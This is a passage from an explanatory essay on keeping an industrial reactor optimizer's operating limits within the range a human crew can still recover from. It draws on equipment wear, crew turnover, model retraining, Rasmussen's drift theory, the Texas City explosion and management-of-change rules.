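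Trust can matter more than either. The optimizer at Boder's refinery earned nothing. If operators run the reactor by hand at 0 K, an optimizer at 15 K earns \$2.4 million a year more than they do, and one restricted to 6.4 K earns \$1.03 million more. If a frightening takeover led operators to leave the unrestricted optimizer on less than 43% of the time, it would earn less than a restricted one that they never switched off.

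The plant can also pay to enlarge the recoverable region instead of restricting the optimizer. It should pay at most \$0.86 million a year to cut the crew's response time from ten minutes to five, whether through drills, a better alarm or a written instruction to go straight to full cooling. An automatic backup that acts within a minute would be worth up to \$1.29 million a year, if it keeps working during the faults that stop the optimizer.

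Raising the maximum extra cooling from 2 to 2.5 K/min would also help, because it would move the reactor's point of no return from 15 to 20 K. A crew with a 10-minute delay could then recover from 11.4 K instead of 6.4 K, which is worth \$0.8 million a year. Nabil and colleagues found the same effect in a simple mechanical example, where 20% more available force cut the necessary back-off by about half.

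These improvements raise profit only if the plant loosens the optimizer's limit, which it should do only after confirming that the improvement works. If engineers raise the limit to 11.8 K because they expect a training course to cut the crew's response time to five minutes, and the crew still takes ten, the next severe takeover will probably end in a trip.

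## How does the recoverable region move as the optimizer, the equipment and the crew change?

A limit that keeps the plant recoverable today may not do so next year. Equipment wears, experienced operators leave, and engineers retrain the optimizer on new data. Most of these changes are gradual.

### Fouling, wear and new feed

If fouling in the jacket cuts the extra cooling by 10%, the point of no return in the one-state reactor falls from 15 to 13 K, a drop of 13%. A crew that needs ten minutes to apply full cooling must start 8.6 K below that point, so its limit falls from 6.4 to 4.4 K, a drop of 31%.

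Other changes also take a larger share of the crew's limit than of the automatic one. (Their sizes are invented.)

| Change | Limit with immediate full cooling | Limit for a 10-minute crew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 K | 6.4 K |
| Fouled jacket: 10% less extra cooling | 13 K | 4.4 K |
| Worn valve: cooling starts a minute later | 14.5 K | 5.0 K |
| More variable feed: worst disturbance 0.6 instead of 0.5 K/min | 14 K | 3.7 K |
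| More active catalyst: self-heating rate 0.12 instead of 0.1 per minute | 12.5 K | 2.8 K |

Catalysts usually lose activity with age, and plants often raise the temperature to compensate. A fresh charge restores the activity at once, so a plant that restarts with the temperature limit set for the old catalyst could be well outside the region from which the crew can recover it.

Fouling is easier to miss. At 6.4 K, the reactor needs 0.64 K/min of extra cooling, which is 32% of the maximum with a clean jacket and 36% with a fouled one. If cooling is proportional to valve opening, the valve opens only 4 percentage points further, even though the crew has lost almost a third of its range.

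The optimizer's model also goes out of date. Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, trained two neural networks on January data from a 660-megawatt power plant to predict a pressure difference across its air preheater. They counted a model as failed once its daily error exceeded twice its test error three times in a row. Both models failed between 7 and 10 April. By then the relationships between the variables had changed, but the sampling interval had also changed from ten minutes to eight, so changes in the plant may not fully explain the failures.

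Retraining on recent data reduced the error to between 1.0 and 1.8 times its original level. Ashraf and colleagues warn that retraining every layer of a network raises the risk that it becomes less accurate on earlier operating conditions. They tested the retrained models only on later April data, so the size of any such loss is unknown. During a recovery, the crew may have to return the plant to a state it last occupied months ago, and a backup controller that relies on a retrained model could choose the wrong route back.

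### Smaller and less practiced crews

If the crew's response slows from 10 to 12 minutes, the crew's limit in the clean reactor falls from 6.4 to 3.4 K. If the jacket is also fouled, the limit falls to 1.4 K. A maintenance engineer might accept the fouling and a shift manager the slower response, without either knowing about the other's decision.

Turnover alone can remove most of a plant's manual experience. If one operator in ten leaves each year, fewer than half of those who once ran a column by hand remain after seven years. Those who stay get less practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It gives no measurements, and the skill-decay experiments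 described earlier used students.

There are better records of how a company can reduce a crew's capacity. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. Liquid escaped and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes what had happened to the crew beforehand:

- In 1999, BP cut fixed costs by nearly 25% and merged two control-room jobs into one. The operator later took on a third unit.
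- By BP's own assessment, running the three units in steady state filled 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. CSB cites a study in which workload more than doubled during upsets, which would have meant over 21 hours of work in that shift.
- BP had shortened training for new operators from five weeks to eight days, on the grounds that it now hired only people with experience or a relevant education.
- No qualified control-room operator on the unit had completed more than 44% of the required training.

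The operator on duty that day had also worked 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts. These conditions left fewer states from which the crew could have recovered the tower, even though the tower itself had not changed.

### How the optimizer's own records widen its limits

Retraining can move the optimizer's permitted region even if nobody decides to change it:

1. The optimizer runs near the edge of the recorded data, because it finds more profit there.
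2. Disturbances and small permitted deviations carry the plant slightly past the edge.
3. The historian stores those hours along with all the others.
4. Engineers fit the next model to the enlarged records and treat the new edge as covered.

If each yearly refit widened a variable's allowed range by 2% (an invented figure), the range would be 22% wider after ten years, with no manual running in the added part. If five variables each widened by that much, the region would have 2.7 times its original volume, and crews would have run the plant by hand in at most 37% of it. The real rate would depend on how strictly engineers draw the boundary and how often the plant strays past it.

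Current methods do little to prevent this. Durkin and colleagues note that historical data can come from any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) lists a human expert, a simple controller and an earlier learned policy as possible sources of training data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) presents a cycle of deployment, offline learning and redeployment as a framework for continual improvement.

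In robotics, *RL-100* (2025) deliberately expands the training set by adding each improved policy's runs, then trains again. This makes sense for a robot that will always act through its policy, but in a plant the crew may have to take over.

The region can also move away from the states operators know if engineers discard old records, as the DeepThermal team did. The AI at Yokkaichi took over the valves in 2022, so a model refitted in 2026 to the last three years of data would be based on little or no manual operation.

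A simple remedy is to label each recorded hour with who or what was moving the valves. All the hours could then improve the model, but only those from manual running, drills and planned tests could extend the region in which the crew is expected to cope. CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under a different identity from users and other machines, for compliance and forensic analysis. It also recommends continually refining models with new plant data. Without the labels, this would reinforce the loop in which the optimizer's own running extends the region.

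### Rasmussen's account of drift

People can widen the limits too. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload is unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Management pushes people away from the economic boundary, and they move away from the workload boundary because they prefer less effort. As they try small variations in how they work, both pressures carry them toward the safety boundary.

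In a plant with several layers of protection, weakening one layer usually has no visible effect. Drawing on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, Rasmussen argues that the layers therefore decay under cost pressure until an ordinary variation in someone's work sets off an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced this drift in a simulation, which shows that his account is coherent but not how often real plants drift.

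An optimizer is designed to follow the cost gradient but stops at its limit, so the people who set the limit come under pressure to raise it. If they raised the reactor's limit by 0.5 K after every quarter without a lost takeover, it would go from 6.4 K to 11.9 K after 11 quarters, far beyond what a 10-minute crew could handle. At 0.3 severe takeovers a year, the rate used earlier to price the restrictions, there is a 44% chance that none would occur in that time, which would leave the plant with a seemingly perfect record.

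Rasmussen doubts that wider margins solve the problem, because people tend to adapt and use up the extra margin. He prefers making the boundary visible and giving people a chance to learn to cope near it.

### Nineteen start-ups at Texas City

The start-up record at Texas City allows a partial test of this account. The procedure required operators to fill the tower until its level transmitter read 50%. The transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the 170-foot tower, so operators could not tell how much liquid was inside once the level rose above that span. CSB examined computer records of the 19 start-ups from April 2000 to the explosion.

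| What happened | Start-ups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Level rose above the transmitter's range | 15 |
| Level stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded its alarm limit | 14 |
| Level stayed in range and pressure within its alarm limits | 1 |

BP did not investigate any of the 18 earlier start-ups. Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they were unaware of the deviations, although managers had access to the data.

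Much of this fits Rasmussen's account. The refinery was under pressure to cut costs, and several defenses had decayed without visible effect. BP had reduced the pressure at which the tower's relief valves opened from 70 to about 40 psi without updating the procedure. On the day of the explosion, a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass on the tower was too dirty to read. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the transmitter indicated about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158.

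The operators' reasons fit Rasmussen's account less well. They overfilled the tower mainly because losing its liquid level could damage the furnace, rather than to save money or effort. In avoiding that danger, they moved toward one they did not know about, which supports Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible.

The totals also show an established habit, which is weaker evidence of drift than a steady movement toward the boundary would be. An investigation of a plant that exploded can't show how many other plants developed similar habits without an accident.

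Fourteen earlier start-ups had gone above the transmitter's range without an explosion. Even if they were independent, the calculation used for simulator trials shows only that the risk of an explosion was below about 19% per start-up. A long run of uneventful operation near the edge of an optimizer's region would likewise be limited evidence that operating there is safe.

### Keeping the limits current

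Some measures that could keep an optimizer's limits up to date as the plant and crew change are established, but most would be new for this purpose.

| Measure | Movement it could catch | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Management-of-change review | Deliberate changes to equipment, procedures, staffing or the optimizer | Required by US law for many changes; reviewing every retrained model is a proposal |
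| Monitoring of spare cooling and valve travel | Fouling, wear and feed changes | Monitoring of limits is established; linking it to the crew's response time is a proposal |
| Scheduled manual running | Loss of practice | Bainbridge recommended it in 1983; using it to set an optimizer's limits is a proposal |
| Expiry dates on crew tests | Forgetting and turnover | Proposal |
| Automatic narrowing of the limits | Any lapse in the evidence | Proposal |

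Management of change means reviewing a change before making it. J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule, which covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The company must consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it.

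"Replacements in kind" are exempt, and a plant's managers might argue that a retrained model with the same inputs and outputs qualifies. That argument would be hard to defend if the new model runs the plant in different states. Engineers could check by running the old and new models through the same simulated month. A short review may be enough if the new model stays within the states from which crews have shown they can recover the plant. Otherwise, the new model needs a full review and new crew tests.

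A plant that retrains often will need people to do these reviews. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change* advises sites with many changes to consider more specific procedures and more staff for the work.

The rules are less clear about crews. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from the enforcement director of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains how the existing rule applies to changes in organization, staffing and policy. CSB had recommended more after Texas City and considered a memorandum much less permanent than amending the rule. In *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, the law firm Fisher Phillips bets that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel specialists have read the memorandum.

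Contra Costa County in California, which includes Martinez, has a firmer rule. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024) explains that covered sites must carry out a review before permanently changing staffing in operations, maintenance, safety or emergency response. A staffing change lasting more than 90 days counts as permanent.

A review helps only if the company acts on it. Reviews at Texas City in 1999 and 2001 called for a second control-room operator during start-ups, but managers did not apply this recommendation to the tower. Reviews also depend on someone proposing a change, so unplanned changes, such as a jacket fouling or a skill fading, do not trigger one.

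Monitoring can catch the fouling. Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a 2026 paper from a control-system vendor, recommends tracking how often and how long a variable stays between its alarm and its trip. The same tools could track spare cooling and valve travel, then convert them into the time a crew would have. For the reactor, rearranging the earlier delay formula gives this time in minutes for a starting temperature $x_0$:

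$$t = 10 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{x_{\text{lim}} - x_0}{5}\right)$$

where $x_{\text{lim}}$ is the current point of no return. At 6.4 K, the time falls from 10 to 8.4 minutes as the jacket fouls. A display of this number would make the boundary visible to operators, as Rasmussen advised.

Forgetting is harder to measure continuously, so a crew's test results should expire, perhaps after a year, or sooner if many of the tested operators leave. The optimizer's limit could then narrow automatically. Suppose the software adds half a minute to the crew's assumed response time each month after the results expire. The reactor's limit would fall from 6.4 K to 5.0 K after two months and to 3.4 K after four. After eight months, there would be no starting temperature from which the crew is assumed able to recover the reactor, and the optimizer would have to hand over to another controller or to a crew that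 is ready to take over.

At the earlier price of \$20 an hour per kelvin, running at 5.0 K instead of 6.4 K costs about \$19,000 a month. This gives the production manager a financial reason to hold the next test on time, so some of the cost pressure Rasmussen describes then favors safety. The closest official advice is CISA's recommendation to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. Narrowing the limit in small steps would be gentler than a sudden cut, which would make the optimizer move the plant quickly.

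Scheduled manual running would keep the crew in practice and provide fresh evidence for the limit, provided the historian marks those hours as manual operation. These runs should stay well inside the limit. The crew should practice at the edge of the recoverable region on the simulator, where a mistake does no damage.
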